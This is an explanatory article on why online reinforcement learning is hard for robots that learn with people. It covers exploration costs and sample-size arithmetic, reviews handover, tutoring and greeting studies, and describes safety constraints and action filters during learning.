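# Why online reinforcement learning is hard to use in human-robot interaction

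## Online reinforcement learning with a person in the environment

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a reward, a number that scores the result, without being told which action was correct. It is online when the system learns while acting, so that its own choices produce the data it learns from. With this method, four-legged robots have learned to cross rough ground and robot hands have learned to turn objects over. The method has achieved less in human-robot interaction, the field concerned with robots that people use or work beside, where every trial involves a person. A poor trial can waste that person's time, make them uncomfortable or sometimes endanger them, and after enough poor trials they can stop taking part.

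### A robot that learns to hand over a mug

Handing someone an object is a convenient example because it is brief and needs two parties. In *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023) had a robot arm learn the task online with twelve people who had never worked with such an arm. The arm picked up a mug and held it out to a seated person, who took it and put it under a coffee machine. Each person did this fifty times. The arm could present the mug in twelve ways, combining one of three angles, a distance of 30 or 45 centimetres, and a movement lasting five or eight seconds.

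The standard terms of reinforcement learning all apply to this set-up except "state". An action is what the robot does, here one of the twelve combinations. The reward was a score between 0 and 1, the mean of three parts: how promptly and attentively the person responded, how comfortable the posture of their wrist and elbow was, and how little energy the arm used. A policy is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, and learning means changing that rule. A state is the situation at a given moment, such as the positions of the mug and of the person's hand. The mug robot's algorithm didn't use states, because it treated every handover as a fresh choice among the same twelve options. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit.

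After each handover the robot updated its estimate of how good the chosen option was:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \frac{\text{reward} - \text{old estimate}}{N}$$

where N is the number of times the robot has tried that option, the latest try included. Suppose that three handovers with one combination averaged 0.60 and a fourth scores 0.80. The new estimate is 0.60 + (0.80 − 0.60)/4 = 0.65, which is simply the average of all four.

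If the robot always chose the option with the highest average reward, it would never learn whether an option that scored badly once had done so by chance. The robot therefore needs to explore, which means choosing an action with an uncertain outcome in order to learn about it. The mug robot tried all twelve options once, then began adding a bonus to each option's average, $c\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln t}{N}\min\{\tfrac{1}{4},V\}}$, where t counts the handovers, N counts the times the option has been tried, V is a cautious upper estimate of how much the option's rewards vary, and c sets how much the robot explores. Lagomarsino and colleagues set c to 0.1. At the twentieth handover, an option with an average of 0.65 over four tries gets a bonus of about 0.04, while one with an average of 0.62 from a single try gets about 0.09. The robot picks the second option, so the person receives the handover that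 looks worse on the evidence so far because the robot has tried it less often.

In most robot tasks an action also changes what the robot can do next. An arm that starts its reach too early may find the person's hand not yet there. The usual objective is then the expected discounted return, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

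Here π is the policy, r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and H is the last step. The discount factor γ, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return for each action in each state. It moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the best action in the next state.

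Whether exploration increases the return also depends on how long the person stays. Suppose γ = 0.9 and each handover is one step. One robot repeats a familiar handover and earns 0.6 every time. Another tries a new handover, earns 0.2, and learns from it how to earn 0.8 on every later one. If the person leaves after three handovers, the robot that explored has the lower return, 1.57 against 1.63. If the person stays for a fourth, it has the higher return, 2.15 against 2.06.

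### Online, off-policy and offline learning

Levine and colleagues distinguish three ways of supplying a learner with data. In classic online learning, the current policy collects the data for its own next update. In off-policy learning, each new version of the policy adds its data to a store, and the learner trains on everything in the store. In offline learning, the learner trains on a fixed dataset that some other policy collected, and it does not act until training is over.

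Off-policy learning makes better use of each attempt, but for the person taking the mug it is still online in the broad sense, because the robot keeps trying things with them. Offline learning avoids these trials by using recorded data. The textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the finished policy may then choose actions that rarely appear in that data, so estimates of their consequences can only be guesses.

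Whether a robot learns before or during deployment is a separate question. A robot can explore by trial and error in a simulator for as long as its designers like before it meets anyone. In *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026), a robot learns to take a parcel from a simulated giver that can slow down, pause or back off while offering the parcel. The paper calls this giver a "partner" and expressly not a "human". *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) uses the word "human" more loosely, describing its policy as trained "with a human in the loop", although the human is a virtual figure that replays motion-capture recordings. Both papers study learning before deployment, so neither shows how a person responds to a robot that is still learning.

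### Partners and supervisors

People have two roles in robot learning, and results for one are easily misapplied to the other. A partner is a person whose responses are part of the task, like the person who takes the mug. A supervisor oversees or corrects the robot as it learns but is not the person it serves.

Much recent work on learning with physical robots relies on human supervisors. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) combines the robot's own attempts with human interventions because interaction is costly and safety limits exploration. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that learning is considerably faster when supervisors take over in hazardous or unproductive moments. But they also describe a "human bottleneck": supervision demands constant vigilance, and fatigue,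 delay and expense limit how long training can run.

If a robot learns under such supervision to push a plug into a socket within an hour, that shows how quickly the method learns to handle objects that behave much the same on every attempt. It is poor evidence of how quickly the method would learn to work with a partner, whose behavior can change between attempts. Unlike a partner, the supervisor expects mistakes and is usually not affected by them, though supervising still takes attention.

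One person can fill both roles. In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee, 2016), a robot handed over a water bottle, and the receiver then either rated the handover from 1 to 10 or said whether it was better than another. The estimated rating rose from 6.8 to about 8 during learning, averaged over five repetitions with a small number of people and a single bottle. Learning began from hand-tuned settings with a grip firm enough not to drop the bottle, so even the first receivers got a passable handover. A baseline policy is a known, acceptable behaviour like this one that is available before the robot has learned anything.

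### What a person adds to the problem

In the ordinary formulation, the next state depends on the present state and on the robot's action. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, add a term for the human:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t^{\text{robot}}, a_t^{\text{human}})$$

The robot does not choose that last term and has to learn it. The model simplifies the problem by assuming that the human's action depends only on the current state, but people also respond to what happened earlier. Someone whom the arm bumped ten minutes ago may reach for the mug more hesitantly, even though the cameras record the same scene as before. Unless the state includes information about the bump, the robot will treat the hesitation as noise.

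People also differ in ways that can corrupt the reward. The mug robot inferred comfort partly from attention and reaction time, on the assumption that people look away from a handover they dislike. This worked tolerably well for most of the twelve participants. The learned distance and speed each matched the stated preferences of nine people, and the learned angle matched those of seven. The assumption failed for two participants. One forced herself to concentrate and moved the same way however the mug arrived, so the robot had little to learn from except its own energy use. The other grew distracted and started late when the robot's movements were easy for him to predict. More handovers would not have helped with either participant, because the reward did not measure their comfort correctly.

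The third complication is that people adapt to the robot. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a non-stationary learning environment, in which the robot and the person each change in response to the other. The averaging rule above is badly suited to this because it gives old scores the same weight as new ones. The fortieth score for an option moves the estimate only a fortieth of the way toward that score. If a person disliked the fast approach at first but has since grown used to it, the estimate will take a long time to reflect the change. Kupcsik and colleagues list the same gap among their limitations, since their policy does not account for the person's response during the handover or how that response changes.

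Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* that human teachers also vary, changing their methods and getting tired or frustrated, but algorithms often treat them as a fixed and reliable source of information.

### The record in 2024 and after

Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, surveyed what reinforcement learning with deep neural networks had achieved on physical robots. They graded each piece of work from Level 0 (tested only in simulation) to Level 5 (deployed in a commercial product). They rated four-legged walking among the most mature areas, and several companies reported that they had built the method into their robots. Object manipulation was less mature, with many impressive demonstrations but few deployments. Human-robot interaction had fewer successes than either, especially in physical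 collaboration. The survey's overview of human-robot interaction covers twelve papers, none above Level 3 (confined real-world conditions).

Tang and colleagues concede that the grading behind this ranking can be subjective, and many papers describe only a single real-world trial. They left out work in which people appear only during training, so their finding concerns people as the robot's partners and is not evidence against learning under supervision. The survey also doesn't cover simple bandit learners like the mug robot's, which uses no deep network.

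Tang and colleagues found that researchers had taken three routes:

- **Train with real people.** Those who did so kept to simple tasks or trained a good initial policy first. In one navigation project, the robot learned a correction on top of estimates that it had already acquired offline.
- **Learn a human behaviour model**, a program that stands in for a person in simulation. Researchers built such models from motion capture, crowdsourced data or reinforcement learning. Work on physical collaboration mostly went this way, probably because online trials demand a person's continuous attention and physical response.
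- **Write the human model by hand.** This served for robots that move through crowds, where simple rules describe pedestrians well enough. It does not extend to many other tasks.

The difficulty was known before 2024. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) reports that the long interactions online learning requires tire people and make them lose interest, and that the difficulty of modelling human behaviour is a serious obstacle to simulation.

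Two later, narrower overviews report the same obstacles. Baraka and colleagues, drawing on three workshops, list learning from few interactions and preventing unsafe behaviour among the open challenges. Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and kept twenty, all with real participants. These studies usually obtained a working initial policy by training before any human feedback. Ten were pilots with fewer than 25 people, and several collected feedback on a simulated robot, so their participants were more like supervisors than partners. Only one study measured trust, and only one measured perceived safety. Neither overview compares human-robot interaction with locomotion or manipulation, so neither updates the ranking by Tang and colleagues, which describes 2024.

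### The argument in steps

The case against letting a robot learn online with its users runs as follows.

1. Learning needs exploration. A robot that never tries an uncertain action cannot discover a better one.
2. Exploration with people is slow. Each trial takes a person's time, and what the robot learns with one person may not hold for the next.
3. Some exploration is dangerous, because an untried movement close to a body can injure.
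4. Lost trust may not return. Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on the robot when its failure would cost them something. If early failures destroy it for good, later improvement comes too late.
5. Simulation cannot yet take over. If simulated people were adequate substitutes, the robot could make its mistakes with them and no user would bear the cost.
6. Therefore the robot must behave acceptably before it starts to learn from its users.

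## How many interactions exploration takes

Exploration costs a person in two ways. The robot needs some number of interactions before it acts well, and each of those interactions is worse for the person than it could have been. These two quantities need not rise together. Fifty handovers that are all nearly as good as the best one cost a person little, while five that each end with a mug on the floor cost a good deal. Researchers measure the second quantity as regret, which after T interactions is

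$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^{*} - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here μ* is the average reward of the best available action, and the other term is the average reward of the action the robot chose at interaction t. Suppose the best way to hand over an object succeeds 70% of the time, and the robot makes a hundred handovers using a method that succeeds 60% of the time. Its regret is 10, which means that on average it fails ten more times than it would have with the best method.

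Nobody can calculate regret while a robot is learning, because it depends on the true averages that the robot is trying to find. Researchers use it to compare exploration rules in theory and in simulation. Regret also sums losses across everyone, so ten failures with one person count the same as one failure with each of ten people.

### A year of testing ten behaviours

Standard statistics gives the number of trials needed to tell two success rates apart:

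$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that if the two behaviours were equally good, the test would wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For success rates of 70% and 60%, the formula gives about 353 trials of each behaviour.

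Testing ten behaviours 353 times each takes 3,530 interactions, or roughly a year at ten a day. If one behaviour succeeds 70% of the time and the other nine 60%, the robot will also fail about 318 more times during that year than if it had used only the best behaviour. These estimates are somewhat low, because making nine comparisons creates nine chances of a false alarm. The usual correction for this raises the count to about 588 trials of each behaviour.

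The number of trials depends heavily on the gap, because the formula squares it. Telling 70% from 40% takes about 40 trials of each behaviour, while telling 70% from 65% takes almost 1,400.

A robot that only has to act reasonably needs much less certainty. After 20 trials each of a 70% and a 60% behaviour, the one with the higher score is the better one about three times in four. If the robot picks the worse one and the person uses it thirty more times, the result is three extra failures on average. Continuing the test to 353 trials of each would mean 333 more uses of the worse behaviour, and about 33 extra failures. The year of testing is needed only to be nearly sure which behaviour is best, and for one user that is often not worthwhile.

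### Spending trials where they help

Testing every behaviour equally often also wastes interactions on behaviours that have already done badly. With an exploration rule, the robot decides at each interaction whether another trial of a behaviour is worthwhile.

The simplest common rule is epsilon-greedy. In each interaction, the robot picks at random from all its actions with a small probability ε, say 0.1, and otherwise takes the action with the best average result so far. If it has ten actions, it tries each one other than the current best about once in a hundred interactions. Collecting 353 trials of one such action would take about 35,300 interactions, or nearly ten years at ten a day. With a fixed ε, the robot also keeps trying actions it has already identified as bad, so regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of interactions. Designers often shrink ε over time for this reason.

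Optimistic exploration is better at choosing which actions to try. Like the mug robot, a robot that uses it adds a bonus to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus is larger for actions the robot has tried less often. A common choice is $\sqrt{2\ln t / N}$, where $t$ is again the total number of interactions and $N$ is the number of times the robot has tried that action.

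Suppose that by the hundredth interaction behaviour A has succeeded in 35 of 50 tries and behaviour B in 6 of 10. A's success rate plus its exploration bonus is 0.70 + 0.43 = 1.13, and B's is 0.60 + 0.96 = 1.56, so the robot tries B. Each try shrinks B's bonus. If B keeps succeeding 60% of the time and no other behaviour competes, the robot returns to A after about two dozen more tries. Regret under this rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of interactions, because the robot tries inferior behaviours less and less often.

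Such a rule saves more interactions when most of the alternatives are clearly worse than the best behaviour. Suppose one of the ten behaviours succeeds 70% of the time, another 60%, and the other eight 40%. A robot that drops the eight weakest after 40 trials each and gives the other two 353 trials each needs 1,026 interactions instead of 3,530, and its avoidable failures fall from about 880 to about 130. The real saving is a little smaller, because a weak behaviour will sometimes survive the first 40 trials by luck. If the other nine behaviours all succeed 60% of the time, none is obviously weak enough to drop early, and the rule saves much less.

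### What raises the count

The example so far has no states, but the best handover may depend on whether the person is sitting or standing and whether one of their hands is full. The robot then faces four situations, and testing ten behaviours separately in each takes 14,120 interactions, or almost four years at ten a day. A neural network can reduce this number by applying what it learned in one situation to similar ones, provided they really are similar.

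Delayed rewards also increase the number of interactions needed. Suppose a robot makes three choices in a row, each from ten behaviours, and finds out only at the end whether the interaction went well. There are a thousand possible sequences. Q-learning does not have to test them all, because it updates the values of earlier states using its estimates for later ones, but early in learning those later estimates are still wrong. People also react late. Akalin and Loutfi describe two remedies in their survey of social robots: one research group modelled how long people take to respond, and another applied praise to actions over a longer period than reproach.

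When users differ, pooling their results can hide which action works best for each person, however many interactions the robot has. Suppose half of all users succeed with handover A 80% of the time and with B 60%, and the other half do the reverse. A robot that pools everyone's results will measure a 70% success rate for both handovers, so it will not learn that the choice matters. If it learns about each person separately, it will find the difference, but it will have to explore again with each new person.

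### Rewards that come from people

The figure of 353 also depends on the robot finding out after each interaction whether it succeeded. When people supply the reward, they often give no feedback. Akalin and Loutfi report that human teachers give feedback less often as learning goes on, because they are bored or tired. If a person reacts to one interaction in four, 353 scored trials take 1,412 interactions. Silence is also hard to interpret, since some people praise correct actions and ignore wrong ones, while others criticize wrong actions and ignore correct ones. In one experiment from their survey, people taught a robot dog when to bark and when to play by stroking or tapping it, but stopped responding after a while. The researchers had to lower the learning rate during these silences so that the dog would not forget what it had learned.

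Many social robots infer the reward from smiles, gaze or posture, and they misread some of these. If a robot records the wrong outcome one time in five, a behaviour that succeeds 70% of the time appears to succeed 62% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed 56% of the time. Telling them apart then takes about 1,050 trials of each, three times as many as without the recording errors. People also make mistakes when they give feedback deliberately. In *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of eight supervisors correcting a simulated robot, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

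People also tend to reward more than they punish. If they give a good rating after half of all failures, the two behaviours appear to succeed 85% and 80% of the time, and the count rises to about 900. In *What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026), visitors to a Japanese shopping mall rated a robot guide from 1 to 7. Earlier field studies had shown that the scores leaned positive, so the researchers counted only a 6 or a 7 as success. With a threshold of 5, most conversations would have counted as successes and the robot would have learned little.

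Finally, the reward shifts as people get used to the robot, so old results become less relevant. Song and colleagues describe a simple correction that multiplies the stored evidence by a factor slightly below 1 at each update, although they report their results without it. With a factor of 0.95, the evidence for an action never amounts to more than about 20 interactions, so a robot that discounts old results this quickly to keep up with a changing person cannot accumulate 353 comparable trials.

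Exploration has to fit into sessions that people are willing to sit through, and ten scored interactions a day for a year is a lot to ask of one person. Inexperienced users may need especially long sessions. Akalin and Loutfi mention a study in which experts could teach a robot a task in the allotted time but novices could not.

### Half an hour with one partner

Several robots have nevertheless learned online with real partners, and some did so quickly. In *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (Tjomsland, Shafti and Faisal, 2019), a person and a robot arm rolled a ball past obstacles to a target on a tray. The robot tilted the tray along one axis, and the person controlled the other axis by tilting a small tray of their own. Neither could reach the target alone. The robot began with no training. It lost a point at every step and gained ten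 when the ball reached the target.

Ten people trained with the robot for about 30 minutes each, which came to 3,000 steps. Each step lasted a fifth of a second, so the robot learned from only about ten minutes of actual movement. To make up for the small amount of data, it replayed stored steps to make 60,000 updates to its networks, or twenty for each step taken.

Each person then played ten test trials with the robot, and the researchers compared the scores with the same person's scores with a human expert. For five people the scores did not differ significantly, though ten trials are too few to show that the two partners were equally good. The other five did worse with the robot. The two groups had already differed in the first 500 steps, when everyone in the first group reached the target more than twice and no one in the second reached it more than once. The robot could learn nothing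 about the target until its random movements and a capable partner had brought the ball there.

Tjomsland and colleagues acknowledge that this worked because reaching the target took few random actions, so the same approach might fail on a harder task. The robot also didn't need to learn anything about its individual partner. Because people got better at the game too, the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from the robot.

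*Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, again reports results within 30 minutes of play and without pre-training. According to *Enhancing Team Performance with Transfer Learning During Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Learning* (Tsitos and Dagioglou, 2022), however, the robot in that experiment had some light pre-training, seven people trained with it for 80 trials of 40 seconds, and some of the teams seem never to have learned the task.

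Tsitos and Dagioglou had seventeen people each play 150 short games in which the person and the robot steered a laser dot to the centre of a square, each controlling one axis. The robot could accelerate the dot in either direction along its axis or leave it unaccelerated. With eight of the participants, the robot took some of its early actions from a policy it had learned with one of the researchers, and this halved the training time. These participants learned faster partly because that researcher had already practised the task for about ten hours.

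### Learning from strangers

A robot in a public place can spread its exploration over many people, so that each person sees little of it. In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues put a humanoid robot in a cafeteria, a reception area and common rooms to learn how to greet people. At each step it could wait, look towards a person, wave, or offer to shake hands. The reward was 1 for a completed handshake, −0.1 for a failed attempt, and 0 for everything else. The robot spent about four hours a day among people for 14 days and trained its network afterwards, because the researchers considered pauses for training during an encounter unacceptable.

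The robot took 13,938 steps in total. The training schedule lowered ε, the probability of choosing an action at random, from 1 to 0.1 over 28,000 steps, about twice as many as the robot took. On that schedule, the robot was still choosing at random in about 55% of its steps on the last day. People in the cafeteria tolerated this because the worst the robot could do was offer a handshake at the wrong time.

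After training, three volunteers judged the network's choices in recorded scenes not used in its training, and approved of 95.3% of them. This is good evidence that the robot had learned when a handshake is appropriate, for instance that someone carrying things has no free hand, but not that people enjoyed meeting the robot during the two weeks or afterwards. In *Show, Attend and Interact*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) gave the robot a more elaborate network and again had it learn from people over 14 days.

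A recent successor, the mall robot of Song and colleagues, learned over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters how to talk to visitors who mostly wanted directions or a chat. It had six settings, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with a concise or detailed style. The researchers used Thompson sampling, a rule that keeps a probability distribution over each setting's success rate. Before each conversation, the robot drew one random value from every distribution and used the setting with the highest draw. It then added the result to that setting's count of successes or failures. A setting with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and is tried again.

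The researchers ran the procedure with three definitions of success: a rating of at least 6, a conversation that ended with thanks or a goodbye, and a conversation of at least two turns. Each version ran for 480 interactions, the first 30 of which tested all six settings equally. The robot came to prefer different settings under each definition, but it is less clear whether it learned to talk better. The researchers also ran a period of random choice for comparison, but it fell mainly on holidays while the learning periods fell mostly on weekdays, and they judged a fair comparison difficult. Divided equally among six settings, 480 interactions would reliably reveal only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. For two of the three definitions, the feedback also depended on three of the researchers, who watched every conversation over a camera and voted on whether it had succeeded.

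### Weeks with the same child

Learning about one person is harder because interactions with other people don't count directly. Park, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, tested this kind of learning with children aged four to six who were learning English or growing up bilingual. A small robot told each child stories in six to eight weekly sessions and learned which sentences suited that child. It used 20 states, based on the child's facial expressions and answers to its questions, and six actions, based on the difficulty of a sentence's words and grammar. The reward gave equal weight to engagement and language learning.

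Of the 67 children, 22 had the learning robot, 22 had a robot with a fixed curriculum, and 23 had no robot. On a final test of new words, children with the learning robot got 51% wrong, compared with 61% for those with the fixed robot and 75% for those with no robot. The difference between the two robot groups was statistically significant, so children benefited from the learning robot even while it was exploring.

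Trial and error may account for little of that benefit. The robot had to learn about 120 combinations of state and action from only about 423 sentences per child, fewer than four per combination. Park and colleagues say that the policy did not converge. They take the differences between the children's policies as a sign of personalisation, because any two children's policies had the same best-rated action in only 21% of states on average. But two policies that picked among six actions at random would match in about 17%, so noise could explain much of the difference. The robot also kept a list of the words each child knew and used it to rate the difficulty of each sentence. This tailored the stories to the child without any exploration, and the fixed curriculum had no equivalent.

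*Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot placed in the homes of 17 autistic children for an average of 41 days. The robot played ten kinds of mathematics game with them and learned which of five difficulty levels to use for each. The reward was the difficulty level, made negative if the child made too many mistakes. The choice of difficulty took more than 100 games, or about ten sessions, to begin to settle. The robot separately learned how much help to give after a mistake, and this settled after 25 to 50 mistakes or requests for help.

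Among the seven children with usable video, those who needed easier games were less engaged, possibly because of the robot's exploration. The researchers suspect that these children had to sit through many games that were too hard before the robot adjusted. Children who find mathematics difficult may also be less interested in mathematics games at any level, and seven children are too few to tell which explanation is right. Every child who took the final test had improved, whether or not the robot had found the right level for them. But all were also in full-time education and therapy, and the study had no control group, so the improvement is weak evidence that the learning algorithm helped.

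Clabaugh and colleagues mention an earlier robot that learned how to show empathy from a 15-minute interaction. It adapted no better than a robot that chose its empathetic behaviours at random.

### Why these robots needed so few trials

None of the robots that learned about separate options came near 353 trials of each.

| Robot | Options | Trials per option | Who narrowed the options | Result of a poor choice |
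|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug handover | 12 | about 4 | Researchers fixed the angles, distances and speeds | A less comfortable reach |
| Mall guide (Song and colleagues) | 6 | 80 | Researchers tried all six settings beforehand | Speech that is too fast or too wordy |
| Storytelling (Park and colleagues) | 120 | 3.5 | Literacy experts chose the 81 books | A story that is too easy or too hard |
| Mathematics games (Clabaugh and colleagues) | 50 | 2.6 when the difficulty began to settle | Educators and researchers designed the games | A game that is too easy or too hard |

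(For the storytelling and mathematics robots, an option is one combination of state and action.)

Small action sets explain part of this. The greeting robot had four actions and the laser-dot robot three, and Akalin and Loutfi found that most social robotics studies also let the robot choose from only a few. A small set reduces the number of comparisons and lets designers choose options that differ noticeably, though it is still just as hard to tell a 70% behaviour from a 60% one. Song and colleagues checked for noticeable differences between their robot's actions before deploying it in the mall.

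Prior structure explains more of the difference in how many interactions the robots needed. The children's robots could choose only among stories and games that experts had already judged suitable, and Clabaugh and colleagues used data from 31 other preschoolers to predict how well a child would do. The ball-and-tray robot had the least prior structure because it learned its movements from nothing, and it is the strongest evidence that online learning with a partner can be fast. But it got a score at every step. It could also measure its progress from the position of the ball, which a motion-capture system tracked precisely, and did not have to infer from a person's face whether they were comfortable.

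Every robot in the table could also make a poor choice at almost any moment without doing much harm, which is why it could act on so little evidence. Exploration does not take too many interactions in such tasks. A robot that chooses among a few acceptable options can start to adapt within an afternoon, even if it never learns for certain which option is best.

The claim is much stronger when a robot has to find a good behaviour among many bad ones, or learn small differences between people from their reactions. None of these studies shows a robot doing either with an ordinary user and without substantial help from its designers. Two works on physical interaction avoid the search. In *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a robot learned three movements from scratch in each of four live sessions, but a person taught it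 those movements, so it did not have to discover them by trial. The robot in *GenPHRI* (2026) bathed and scratched people using policies trained on simulated demonstrations, with no further training on real bodies. Even a few poor trials may be too many in tasks like these, because a poor trial means pressing too hard on someone's skin.

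## Keeping people physically safe while the robot learns

A robot may hurt several people while learning to bathe them, even if it is gentle with everyone once training ends. Safety during learning is a limit on every action the robot takes in training, including exploratory ones, while safety of the finished policy concerns only what the robot does after training.

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets at a table where a simulated person was working. Without any protection, the arm hit the person in about 20% of its 6,000 attempts, or roughly 1,200 times in one training run. With a real person at the table, those collisions would have been unacceptable even if the final policy was harmless.

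### Measured and perceived safety

Measured safety is based on quantities that instruments can record, such as force, speed and distance. Perceived safety is a person's sense of whether the robot might hurt them. A robot can be safe in either sense without being safe in the other.

Emergency stops can make a robot measurably safer without making people feel safe. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) describes an arm that always stopped before it could hit a person, but had to make an emergency stop in 2.5% of its steps. At five steps a second, the rate in the 2022 experiments, it would brake about once every eight seconds. Thumm and colleagues point out that sudden braking can be uncomfortable for people. An arm that repeatedly lunges and freezes beside someone's head is unlikely to feel safe, even if it always stops in time.

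Manufacturers sell robot arms called "cobots" for work near people. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) warns that people believe the design makes these arms inherently safe and so take inadequate precautions. Even a light arm with rounded edges can burn someone if it is carrying a hot metal bolt.

People's reactions show only how safe they feel. If a robot takes its reward from whether people seem comfortable, as the mug robot partly did, it can earn a high reward for a dangerous movement that nobody notices.

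### Limiting the average cost

A common way to add safety to reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman analysed in the 1990s. Each action earns a reward, as before, and also incurs a cost, for instance 1 for a hard knock and 0 for anything else. The learner looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit d:

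$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma_C^{\,t}\, c_t\right]\le d$$

Here c is the cost of an action and γ_C discounts later costs as γ discounts later rewards.

Suppose the limit d is 0.1 knocks per session, without discounting later knocks. A policy meets this limit if it knocks one person in ten once, or if it knocks one person in 100 ten times and never knocks the others. Because the limit applies to the average over all sessions, it allows serious harm to a few people as long as most are unhurt.

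In theory, setting d to zero would rule out both policies. But the learner has to estimate the expected cost from a limited number of trials, and zero cost in those trials does not prove that the expected cost is zero. Thumm and colleagues note that most implementations set d above zero anyway.

Many constrained learners enforce the limit through a penalty. Writing J for the expected return and J_C for the expected cost, they maximise

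$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

and raise the penalty weight λ whenever the cost they observe is above d. If λ starts at zero, the first knocks do not lower the robot's score at all, and it is these knocks that push λ up. A large λ from the start does not solve this, because the robot still doesn't know which actions lead to knocks. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, observe that a robot learning without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one.

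Designers can reduce the number of injuries a robot needs to learn from by training it on records of past accidents, or by counting any approach within 20 centimetres as a violation so that it learns from near misses. They still have to find the right size of penalty. In a simulated navigation game, Thumm and colleagues gave a robot a fixed penalty for each emergency stop. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while 0.1 made the robot avoid emergency stops above all else and do much worse at the game. A method that automatically adjusts the penalty failed in their task with a simulated person, even after exhaustive tuning. But it sharply reduced presses of the wrong button in the game, so it may suit preferences that can be violated without injuring anyone.

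### A small risk repeated thousands of times

A risk that looks negligible for one action adds up over a training run. If each action has a 0.1% chance of breaking a safety limit, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in 4,800 actions is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{4800}\approx 0.992$$

or about 99%, and the average number of violations is 4.8. A robot that chooses five actions a second takes 4,800 of them in 16 minutes. Real violations tend to cluster, for example around one person who moves unpredictably. Clustering makes a session without any violation more likely, but whoever is present for a cluster suffers several.

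To keep the chance of any violation in those 16 minutes below 1%, the risk per action has to be about two in a million. Testing alone could hardly establish this, because the robot would have to take about 1.4 million actions without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the risk was that low. That would take about 80 hours of continuous movement, and the result would hold only for the policy tested, which changes whenever the robot learns something.

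### Checking each action before the robot takes it

A safety filter checks each action the learner proposes and replaces any that could break a safety limit. The robot can then explore with an untested policy, because the safety guarantee comes from the filter. Thumm and Althoff's filter is one example.

1. Every 200 milliseconds, the learner proposes a new position for the arm's joints.
2. A planner turns this into a movement and also prepares a stopping movement that brakes as hard as the motors allow.
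3. The filter calculates every place that any part of the person's body could reach before the arm comes to rest. It assumes that sensors locate the person's joints to within a known error and that none of them moves faster than 2 metres per second.
4. It checks whether the arm could touch any of those places if it followed the proposed movement for the next 4 milliseconds and then stopped.
5. If contact is impossible, the arm makes those 4 milliseconds of movement. Otherwise it carries out the last stopping movement that passed the check.

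The filter repeats the check 250 times a second. The arm starts at rest and moves only when it has a verified way to stop afterwards, so it always has one. With the limits in the experiment, a joint at full speed takes a little under a quarter of a second to stop, while a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers about 45 centimetres. If the filter checked only once per proposal, it would have to allow for up to 40 centimetres more, and the arm would have to stop much sooner.

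A safety system can replace an unsafe action with something other than a full stop. Gu and colleagues describe three approaches: replacing the action with a safe one, projecting it onto a nearby safe one, and masking, which restricts the learner to safe actions from the start.

Thumm and Althoff tested their filter in two simulated tasks. In the task with random targets, it prevented every collision with a moving arm. By the end of training, the arm reached its target in about 65% of attempts, the same as without the filter, although it learned slightly more slowly. In another 10%, the person walked into the arm while it was standing still, which the researchers count as safe. The remaining 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way.

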